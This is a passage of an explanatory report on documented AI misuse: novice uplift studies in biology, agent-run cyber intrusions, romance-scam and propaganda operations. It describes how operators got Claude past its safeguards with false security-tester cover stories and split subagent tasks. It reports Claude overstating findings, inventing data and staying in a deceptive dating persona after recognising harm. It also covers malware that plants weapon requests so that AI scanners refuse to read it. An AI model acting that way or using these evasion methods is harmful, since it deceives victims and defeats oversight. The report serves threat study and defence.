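Telling a chatbot how to persuade may not help. Earlier research found that instructing models to rely on information made them more persuasive, but Chen, Kalla and Le gave the same instruction and found no overall benefit. GPT-4.1 did worse with the instruction, moving opinion by 12.7 points, compared with 17.1 without it.

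### Novices and biology

Two studies from February 2026 examined whether AI helps beginners with biology that could be used to cause harm, and their results seem almost contradictory. Both used models available in 2025 and compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison with experts was uneven because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, but the advantage over other novices is hard to dismiss.

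Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks modelled on the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to AI models with the safety classifiers disabled, so the trial measured what the models could contribute without that protection.

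The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, though one more success in the AI group would have almost erased the difference. With so few successes, the true success rate with AI could be anything from a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit.

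Some of the secondary results favoured AI. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked across the tasks. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

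A modest benefit to novices from using AI fits the trial's data better than no benefit, but a fourfold benefit like the one in the computer-based study looks unlikely.

The two studies probably differ largely because one was further from the real task. A written answer can describe how to handle a delicate sample, but somebody still has to do it. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because it could show them what to do with their hands. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a beginner is unlikely to spot such errors. Over the eight weeks, confidence in AI fell among the people who were using it and rose among those who were not allowed to.

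Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in computer-based tasks. Models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, so the novices were evidently not using all of the models' ability. Uplift could rise without any improvement in the models if novices become better at using AI or if software does more of the prompting for them.

Even the laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt would be. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one project. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are considerably stronger. Anthropic reports that its evaluations of 2025 models clearly showed that those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones.

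Biological advice is also hard to treat as a single output. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports OpenAI's conclusion that making a biological weapon would probably require someone to keep asking a model for help over weeks or months. If so, a single answer would add very little, and it is better to measure what a person achieves over a long project, as Hong and colleagues tried to do.

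### An exploit for an unknown flaw

Experiments can measure uplift, but usually not among actual criminals. In May 2026, Google described an exploit that criminals had already built for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's developers. It was the first zero-day exploit Google had found that it believed someone had developed with AI. Several cybercrime groups were planning to use it against many targets at once.

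The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the exploit alone would not have let anyone in. Google told the developers about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

Google has "high confidence" that AI helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, though it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. Part of its evidence is the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, unusually thorough explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This style strongly suggests that a model wrote the code, but it is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked an assistant to write the program.

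The type of flaw gives Google's view some further support. The developers had written an exception that contradicted the tool's own security check. Traditional scanning software looks for crashes and unsafe handling of data, so it tends to miss contradictions like this. A language model can detect that the code does not do what its authors meant, but so could a careful human reader. Nobody can calculate the uplift without knowing whether these groups had such a reader, and Google reports no victims from whom to estimate the harm.

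### Biological research with Claude

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, as well as the specific agents and techniques.

Three of the cases involved viruses and two involved venoms or toxins. All five projects could have led to medicines, vaccines or a better understanding of disease, and the two on toxins had largely therapeutic aims. Anthropic was concerned because the same knowledge could make a pathogen or poison more dangerous. It also had other reasons for concern, such as a link to a military institute in one case and a researcher's request to keep descriptions vague in another.

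Claude's contribution varied widely. In one of the virus cases, safety classifiers blocked the work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical, such as help with data analysis and study design. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistical plan. The classifiers did not stop it because the proposal focused on weakening a virus.

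These users were working scientists, so the trials with novices are a poor guide to what they gained. An experienced virologist can write a grant application without AI. The hour with Claude may have saved days or weeks, but Anthropic could not compare the result with what the applicant would have written unaided. A proposal is also still far from an experiment, and even further from a weapon.

Anthropic sees the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are using its models for significant dual-use work and getting around its restrictions to do so, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". In 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it also found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

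The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, as calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" drawing on leading AI models. The published details do not establish that any of these scientists was developing a weapon. But Anthropic points out that their apparent innocence isn't very reassuring, because most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

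## How AI agents carry out cyber intrusions

The zero-day exploit that Google described in May 2026 could have let the criminals bypass a second login check, but they would still have had to explore the victim's network, find something worth stealing and copy it out. Each of those steps depends on the results of the previous one. An agent can carry out such steps itself, and AI companies have given more detail about how agents do this in intrusions than in any other kind of misuse.

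### The working loop

Suppose someone tells an agent to obtain the guest records of a hotel chain. The agent makes a plan that begins with finding out which of the chain's computers are reachable from the internet. It runs a scanning program that lists forty machines, notes that one has an outdated booking system, and decides to examine that one next. If this fails, it records the failure and picks another machine. It continues until it has the records, has nothing left to try, or reaches a point where its owner has told it to stop and ask.

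Attackers automated their scans long before language models existed. But a conventional script follows a sequence fixed in advance, and it tends to fail when a reply takes an unexpected form. A model can read an unfamiliar error message and try something else. Software developers value coding agents for the same reason, so it is unsurprising that Claude Code appears in so many of these cases.

The loop is vulnerable to errors because each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intrusion takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can never correct an error, it completes the intrusion in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its attempts. If it notices every failure and can retry once with the same odds, its success rate rises to 99.75% per step and about 95% for the whole intrusion. Agents therefore do best where failure is obvious, such as when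 a password doesn't work. If an agent doesn't notice an error, such as recording a worthless document as a secret, the error stays in its notes and misleads it later.

### Subagents, playbooks and memory

Attackers extend this loop much as software companies do. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group with thirteen agents collecting material on a schedule, also ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms". A lead agent split the work of exploring a network among many subagents, which worked in parallel. This saves time and keeps each subagent's task small enough to handle well. Each subagent also receives only its own part of the work, which may make it less likely to recognise an attack.

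A playbook is a file of instructions that the agent reads before it starts. An experienced attacker can describe a method once, in ordinary language, and reuse it against victims with different networks, because the agent works out the details each time.

Persistent memory lets an agent resume a campaign that is too long for one session. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords, standing instructions and the state of each intrusion for use in later sessions.

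The same group combined these methods to look for unknown flaws in security products. Its agents studied the products' software, formed hypotheses about possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, and tested the code on copies in the group's own laboratory, revising it until it worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Research of this kind suits an agent particularly well, because the test gives a clear answer and a failed attempt costs almost nothing. On a real victim's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm. (Two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.)

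Other attackers also added checks, which they needed because their agents' claims were unreliable. The Russian-speaking criminals whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50020 had each finding retested for working access before adding it to a report. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, assigned some subagents to vet different AI models' findings.

### What people keep for themselves

In the intrusions that Anthropic reported in September 2026, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, but how much they did in between varied widely. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, often gave Claude a broad goal, such as using a stolen password, and let it examine the network and write and run programs until it had finished. According to Anthropic, very often the operator may not have understood the network.

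The affiliates still had to turn what they stole into money by selling it, extorting the victim or using it to reach the victim's customers. One claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was also extorting.

People may choose the targets themselves because the choice depends on things an agent does not know, such as what a government wants to find out or which victims would attract unwelcome attention. GTG-10007 aimed its automated work at organisations around the world, but its operators carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

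### GTG-1002, phase by phase

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what is still the best-documented agentic intrusion. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it while banning accounts and notifying victims. It attributed the campaign to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

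The operators connected Claude Code to security-testing programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for giving models access to tools. Most of these programs were free and open-source, and legitimate testers use them every day. The group's own code mainly connected these programs to each other.

Claude's training should have led it to refuse, so the operators told it that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. They also gave its subagents small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. These tactics worked long enough for the operators to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

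Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part |
| Reconnaissance | Catalogued the systems of several targets in parallel | Told Claude to explore, with little further guidance |
| Finding flaws | Found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested it and reported the results | Approved the move to active exploitation |
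| Collecting passwords and moving through the network | Extracted passwords and other credentials, and worked out which systems each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Documentation | Kept detailed records throughout | Apparently passed lasting access on to other teams |

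People made few decisions, but they made the most consequential ones. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes. People's share of the combined time in these examples would be about 1% to 14%.

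Anthropic estimates that Claude independently carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work across the whole campaign. Tactical work does not include choosing the victims or deciding how the stolen information would be used.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the attackers breached roughly one target in six. This rate is hard to judge without knowing how a human team would have done against the same organisations. But some of the victims were valuable, and Anthropic believes this was the first documented case of an agent gaining access to major technology companies and government agencies to collect intelligence.

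Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Labelling a public document as secret is a more serious error than reporting a false password, because the first login attempt exposes the password, while the mislabelled document can go unnoticed until someone who knows the subject reads it.

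### Objections to Anthropic's account

According to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), some security researchers called Anthropic's report "made up" and others accused the company of overstating the incident.

One complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses the attacker used. Companies that report an intrusion usually publish these so that others can search their own records for them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant, Kostas T, who described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value" for this reason. The report also gives no evidence for blaming the Chinese state, so outsiders cannot check that claim either.

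Anthropic wrote that it had shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some of the people who most needed the indicators may have received them privately. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several other groups. Guru and colleagues published some of the techniques that GTG-1002 used. These techniques help analysts classify the campaign but would not help an outsider confirm that it happened.

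Other critics questioned whether the campaign was new. A press article reproduced in the AI Incident Database quotes the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont: "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." Anthropic largely agrees about the tools, stressing that the group relied on standard ones, but concludes that such attacks could spread quickly because they require no rare software. Later events favour Anthropic's view. The company has found criminals and a lone hacktivist working in the same way, and Google's investigators have separately found attackers using agents in live intrusions.

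How autonomously Claude acted is harder to settle. Anthropic argues that the pace of the campaign, with thousands of requests at peak and several operations per second, proves that the group was not simply conversing with Claude. That seems right, since nobody types that fast. But an ordinary script can also send several requests a second, so speed alone doesn't show who was making the decisions. Anthropic's description is ambiguous on this point. It describes Claude as breaking the attack down into tasks, but also says that the surrounding software tracked the attack, managed the move between phases and sequenced Claude's responses. The people who wrote that software may have made some of the choices that look like Claude's.

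The 80% to 90% estimate also probably understates the human share of the work, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. It could not observe the hours people spent building the framework, discussing targets or reading what they had stolen. This does not show that the campaign was invented, and an invented account would be unlikely to include so few successes or such a frank description of Claude's errors. The safest reading is that Claude did most of the technical work between a few human approvals, and that nobody outside Anthropic can reliably estimate the percentage.

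### Data extortion through Claude Code

A few months before finding GTG-1002, Anthropic caught a cybercriminal using Claude Code to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) labels the case GTG-2002 and estimates that it may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

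The criminal gave Claude Code a playbook with his preferred methods, his priorities for choosing victims, and a cover story that he was testing networks under official support contracts. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses. During live intrusions, it identified important computers, collected credentials, and advised on how to gain further access. It also disguised malicious programs as legitimate Microsoft tools and tried new disguises when earlier ones failed.

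It then went through the stolen files, which included medical records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. From the victims' financial records it worked out how much to demand, and it wrote ransom notes that quoted their own figures back at them. The demands generally ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. It also drew up "profit plans" comparing extortion with other ways of making money from the data, such as selling it or blackmailing the individuals named in it. (The ransom notes printed in the report are Anthropic's simulations, and the report does not mention whether anyone paid.)

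This criminal delegated parts of the business that GTG-1002's operators kept for themselves. He used scans to find vulnerable organisations rather than choosing every victim in advance, and Claude helped decide which data to take and how much to demand for it. He kept control of the overall goal, the rules for choosing among targets and, it seems, much of the moment-to-moment direction. In August Anthropic emphasised that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions. In November, when contrasting the case with GTG-1002, it said humans were still very much directing operations. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can supervise an intrusion closely and still let the model help set the ransom. But the change of emphasis shows that descriptions of autonomy depend heavily on the comparison being made.

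### Russian espionage and self-repairing tools

GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group, delegated a different kind of work and targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic says its attribution fits public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking team.

Security products recognise much malicious software by its known features. Spies traditionally used a set of tools until defenders learned to recognise it, then spent time and money replacing it. GTG-20006 used AI agents for this work. The agents monitored whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if one could, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. As in GTG-10007's search for flaws, the agents could clearly test whether they had succeeded. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get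 past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't report how quickly GTG-20006 got past them.

Other workflows set up phishing websites, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials, moved through networks, and helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

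The people involved spent most of their time revising the written instructions that drove these workflows. They also appear to have chosen what to steal, since the recurring interest in Ukraine and drone technology reflects a government's priorities. Anthropic describes the live intrusions as taking place under the group's direction. Some of the work also seems to have been slow. The group spent several days reverse-engineering stolen software for a drone's vision system and learned a lot from it, including details of an unannounced product.

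### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google's September 2026 threat report describes an attack in which the agents had a much narrower job. A criminal who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud computing account and used it as a base for stealing credentials from third parties. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker planned, built and ran the credential theft in less than six hours with a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents, and captured thousands of credentials.

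The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose, and kept changing the internet addresses they worked from. Because they were running on the first victim's account, their traffic came from legitimate addresses.

It is less clear whether the six hours include the break-in. ITPro's opening sentence attributes it to the AI agents, but SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the attacker breaking into the cloud account first and assembling the agents afterwards. SiliconANGLE's version fits better with the rest of both articles. The playbooks were also ready beforehand, so somebody had already done part of the planning. The person therefore supplied the method, the goal and probably the starting point, and the agents did the repetitive work at scale. Neither article describes what happened to the credentials, and selling them or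 using them to break in elsewhere would have been a separate job.

Collecting passwords from thousands of badly protected systems was an easier assignment than GTG-1002's, because an agent can skip the difficult systems when it doesn't have to get into a particular one, such as a specific ministry's.

### Malware that queries a model

In all these cases the attacker's agent runs the tools, usually from a computer the attacker controls. Some malicious programs instead run on the victim's computer and send requests to a language model for new code or instructions. Investigators need to distinguish these programs from malware that a model only helped to write, which may not contact any model once it is finished.

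In November 2025 Google reported the first examples of malware that used AI models to generate scripts, disguise its own code or create functions on demand. The malware families included PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and Google called the technique "still nascent". In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, experimental malware that prompted Gemini for code to download and run another malicious program. PROMPTSPY, which Google described in May, came closer to being an agent because the model interpreted the state of the infected system and generated commands to suit it.

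Malware that gets instructions from an AI model as it runs is more flexible, because it doesn't have to contain every instruction in advance, and it gives defenders less fixed code to recognise. But it depends on a connection to the model. If it uses a commercial service, the provider can see its requests and cut it off. Attackers can avoid this by running a model themselves. SiliconANGLE reports that a suspected Chinese group, UNC6508, appeared to have put open-weight models, which anyone can download, inside cloud systems it had broken into.

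Some malware contains text written for AI models to read. SiliconANGLE describes malicious files containing extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons. The criminals probably included these requests so that a defender's AI scanner would refuse to process the file and miss the harmful code underneath, rather than to get an answer.

### Google's findings in November 2026

Google found a system that came close to being a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, ten weeks after writing in September that it had not yet seen one. Its investigators discovered the system, a group of agents called exploit_agent, on an exposed server that also held data stolen from victims. When the makers of a popular web application announced a security fix, the system compared the code before and after, inferred the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran it (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI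 agent writing and launching exploits*). Websites whose owners had not yet installed the fix would have been vulnerable.

The system used several models, some commercial and some running locally. Comments in its files were in Russian, and the stolen data pointed to an interest in French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or a state.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe the attack was the first that AI ran from start to finish, with no human involved at any stage. The passage he quotes from Google is narrower and refers to attackers fully automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation", which are two stages of an intrusion. The attackers' server also held scripts for guessing passwords, exploring networks and installing backdoors, including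 one that removed rival attackers' backdoors, but their presence doesn't show that an agent chose when to run them. Somebody also had to build the system and supply its API keys, and a comment in one file described it as a "pilot".

Google's rating of the threat supports the narrower reading. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that the company rated the threat "Stage 5", in which models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That would also describe GTG-1002. What is new is that exploit_agent apparently needed no approval before attacking, whereas GTG-1002's operators decided whether to attack.

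Most of the other attackers in Google's report automated particular tasks and phases. Several used agent systems published for legitimate security testing. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had already warned of highly automated intrusions with such tools. On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about one of them, ARTEX, which attackers had been using since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Otto adds that Google saw two other tools, CAIRN and PentAGI, used against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia.

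These tools can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics according to the target's responses. They also "trade stealth for velocity", in Google's words, leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, though Google expects them to become stealthier. So for now they probably appeal more to a criminal who wants a quick theft than to a spy who hopes to stay in a network for years.

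Attackers' methods of breaking in have changed much less than their speed. They still rely on stolen passwords and on software that its owners have not updated, and Markovic quotes Google as writing that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". In a Google statement that Mancini quotes, John Hultquist, chief analyst of the company's threat intelligence group, said the attacks exploit problems that nobody has fixed and do not depend on groundbreaking methods. Even exploit_agent, despite its autonomy, looked for flaws that already had a fix.

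Zero-days became more common in 2026. Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August, up from a monthly average of 8 in 2025. That count covers all attackers, though, and does not show how many used AI to find the flaws.

AI-written exploits do not always work. After the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, people published hundreds of supposed exploits within days. Most were probably AI-generated, and most did nothing. An agent that runs its own exploits can discard the ones that fail, but defenders have to work out which of the published exploits work.

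## Fraud, influence and surveillance operations

An agent breaking into a network finds out within seconds whether a password works, whereas fraudsters and propagandists have to wait to see whether people believe them. Their material is also much more ordinary than an exploit. Most of it is flirtatious messages, news articles and office reports, which do harm because the operators combine them with fake identities, payment systems and audiences.

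AI can produce content in bulk that people or ordinary software then use in an operation. It can also carry out steps of the operation itself, such as talking to victims. Some operators use it for both, but a surprising number use it mainly for translation and paperwork instead.

### The dating apps

GTG-15001, the Chinese studio that advertised its dating apps as fully human although they were filled with AI personas, used Claude both to build the apps and to play the personas. To reach customers, it first had to get the apps through Apple's and Google's reviews. Anthropic found developer documents describing a part of the interface that appeared only during an app store's review. The studio also disguised the similarities between its apps so that the stores would not connect them, and it could hide its links to outside payment companies during a review.

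CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) also reports that the studio wanted American customers. Customers saw a feed of profiles to accept or reject, about a quarter of which belonged to real people who did gig work for the studio. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas over two weeks in April 2026.

Matches and messages used up an allowance that customers could refill by buying coins in the app. The studio therefore made money from conversation and didn't need the fake medical emergencies or investments that romance scammers usually invent. Claude wrote 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most 94 each. That average probably combines many people who soon lost interest with some who kept paying.

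The studio divided the work among several models, ordinary software and the gig workers:

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Holding conversations as the AI personas | Claude |
| Suggesting replies for the gig workers to send | A small model from another provider |
| Scoring the attractiveness of faces and checking photos and voices | The same small model |
| Making profile pictures | An image-editing model |
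| Live video calls and following customers on social media | Gig workers |
| Inventing likes and visitors, and playing recorded "video" | Ordinary software |
| Selling coins and taking payment | Ordinary software and outside payment companies |

The gig workers earned money for each message, call and follow. For messages, the small model offered three replies and the worker tapped one, which stopped Claude from sending an automatic reply at the same time. Claude could apparently answer if the worker didn't, so someone who matched with a real person might still have been talking to Claude.

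Real people probably helped the studio more than their share of the profiles suggests. A sceptical customer who had one live video call would be more likely to trust the whole app, including the personas that always had an excuse not to appear on camera. The studio's software also tracked which customers had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

The operation combined bulk content with automation. Claude wrote an enormous number of messages and kept thousands of conversations going without a person choosing each reply.

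### Why the model could not see the fraud

Claude based each reply on the conversation and the studio's instructions for the persona. The studio instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move the conversation through a fixed series of stages.

An honest companion app might give a model similar instructions, since many customers would not enjoy a character who kept announcing that it was software. A customer could write that he has had a hard day, and the character could reply that it has been thinking about him, in exactly the same words on both apps. But the honest app's customer knows that he is talking to AI, while the studio had told its customers that they were not, in advertising that was not part of the conversation.

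The payments were invisible for a similar reason. The app counted the messages and sold the coins, so a persona never had to ask for money, and a reviewer who read the whole conversation would have seen more flirtation but no sale.

Even so, the instructions included a rule against ever admitting to being automated, which is suspicious when the customer sincerely wants to know. The fraud may have been undetectable from inside the conversation, but in a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway. In some of these, customers had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

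Anthropic gives no estimate of what the customers lost. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* discusses the case alongside a 38% rise in romance scam losses last year, with older Americans losing more than $500 million. Those figures don't show how much of the increase is due to AI. They may also leave out people who bought coins on apps like these, since many would never have realised there was anything to report.

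### Two scams from Cambodia

OpenAI's February 2026 report divides scams into three stages. The scammer makes contact (the "ping"), stirs up a strong emotion (the "zing"), and then takes the money (the "sting"). AI can help the scammer at any stage.

"Date Bait", the romance scam aimed at young Indonesian men, began with paid advertisements that targeted people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The automated receptionist asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There the scammers introduced him to a fake dating platform, which displayed AI-generated announcements congratulating fictitious customers on their prizes. A "mentor", a human worker using ChatGPT, pressed him to complete a series of increasingly expensive "missions".

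In the last stage, the scammers invented fees to extract a final payment, which they called the "kill". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a nonexistent data error. (OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but at the exchange rates of the time it was closer to $1,200.) Once a victim had sent as much as he could, the scammers blocked him and closed the case.

The scammers also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and to help track the performance of departments with names like "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team". The workers' messages suggested that the scheme took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. The scheme used some bulk content and some automation, but people still handled the stages at which victims paid.

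The other scheme, "False Witness", targeted people who had already lost money to scammers. Its operators posed as at least six law firms offering to recover the money, and one of their websites impersonated the FBI's internet crime complaint centre. They used ChatGPT to produce advertisements and fake credentials, including a New York bar association card. They told victims they would pay nothing until all their money was recovered, then demanded deposits and a 15% "service fee".

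The scammers' most common request to ChatGPT was for translation, sometimes with an instruction to sound like an American or a lawyer. A person conducted every conversation, so this was not automation, and it involved little bulk content. Even a few such messages can help a scammer whose poor English would otherwise be one of his main problems, because they let him reply convincingly as an American lawyer.

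OpenAI considers the distribution method, such as targeted advertisements or mass text messages, a significant factor in whether a scam succeeds, regardless of how much AI the scammers use. It cautions that its evidence is too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

### Two fake news operations

Distribution matters just as much in propaganda. GTG-54002, the French advertising agency with about 70 invented news sites, built its distribution network before it had much content. It registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and invented journalists to sign the articles. Most of the fake accounts that commented on the stories were created in June and July of that year.

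The agency had no consistent politics, so Anthropic believes it was selling influence to paying clients. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from the work of real journalists. It might turn one news story into two versions with opposite slants for different audiences, or add a political angle to a story that had none. The agency also moved stories into countries where they had no relevance and removed the original context. Links between the articles helped the sites rise in search results.

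Anthropic says the sites focused heavily on the Democratic Republic of Congo, with articles that typically supported its government on mining deals and the conflict with Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about that conflict within three minutes. Yet only 318 of at least 8,913 articles, less than 4%, dealt with the country. Much of the rest may have been filler that made the sites look like newspapers and improved their search rankings. If so, the total number of articles is a poor measure of how much propaganda the clients were paying for.

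GTG-54006 was a much smaller operation, in which one person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh used Claude to invent news in favour of the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work. The intended audience was rural supporters with limited literacy, so the stories had to work as video.

The operator wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image descriptions from Claude in each batch. Another company's model probably turned the descriptions into pictures, since Claude could not generate images. The material then passed through shared folders, became audio and video, and went to a second program that scheduled uploads to YouTube well in advance. The operator also planned to feed it into continuous livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

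Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, equivalent to 100 batches. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Each account produced three or four batches on average, so its records would have shown only a small part of the scheme. But a single batch would have revealed far more than a single message from a dating persona, because it contained invented stories smearing real political parties.

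Both operations automated the production of bulk content, but ordinary software did most of the automating, since it determined when to call Claude and where to send the result. The agency presumably still needed people to find clients and decide what each site should argue, while the Bangladeshi operator needed nobody else.

A third group, which Anthropic links to the exiled Iranian opposition movement People's Mojahedin, delegated much more to the model. Its members used a shared AI agent to copy a real activist's Telegram account. Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style. As in the dating studio, it then conducted the conversations itself, discussing politics live with his contacts in Iran, who apparently did not know AI was involved. The group also analysed almost 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. One fabricated headline went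 to just over 30 people, a tiny audience for propaganda, but each recipient thought it came from someone they knew.

### A Chinese operator with several models

Before its February 2026 report, OpenAI banned an account belonging to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, this person had asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, which was to include negative comments from fake social media accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents.

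Two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report that was clearly about the same campaign. The operators had evidently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found posts with a hashtag from the report on several platforms, and none appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

The user's other reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. They also described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. Most of this seems to have involved models that the teams ran on their own computers. One report mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that anyone can download, but OpenAI could not confirm them.

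From its ChatGPT records alone, the programme looked like an office worker editing reports. The bulk content and any automation came from other models, whose use OpenAI could not observe. But outsiders know how the programme worked mainly because of the edited reports, which let OpenAI see much more of it than a collection of the posts would have.

The programme's results varied greatly. The user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. The campaign against Takaichi did even worse. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

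Audience size is a poor measure of harassment. According to the user, operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone to convince people that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. The user also claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States, a threat that only had to reach one person.

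### How many people saw the propaganda

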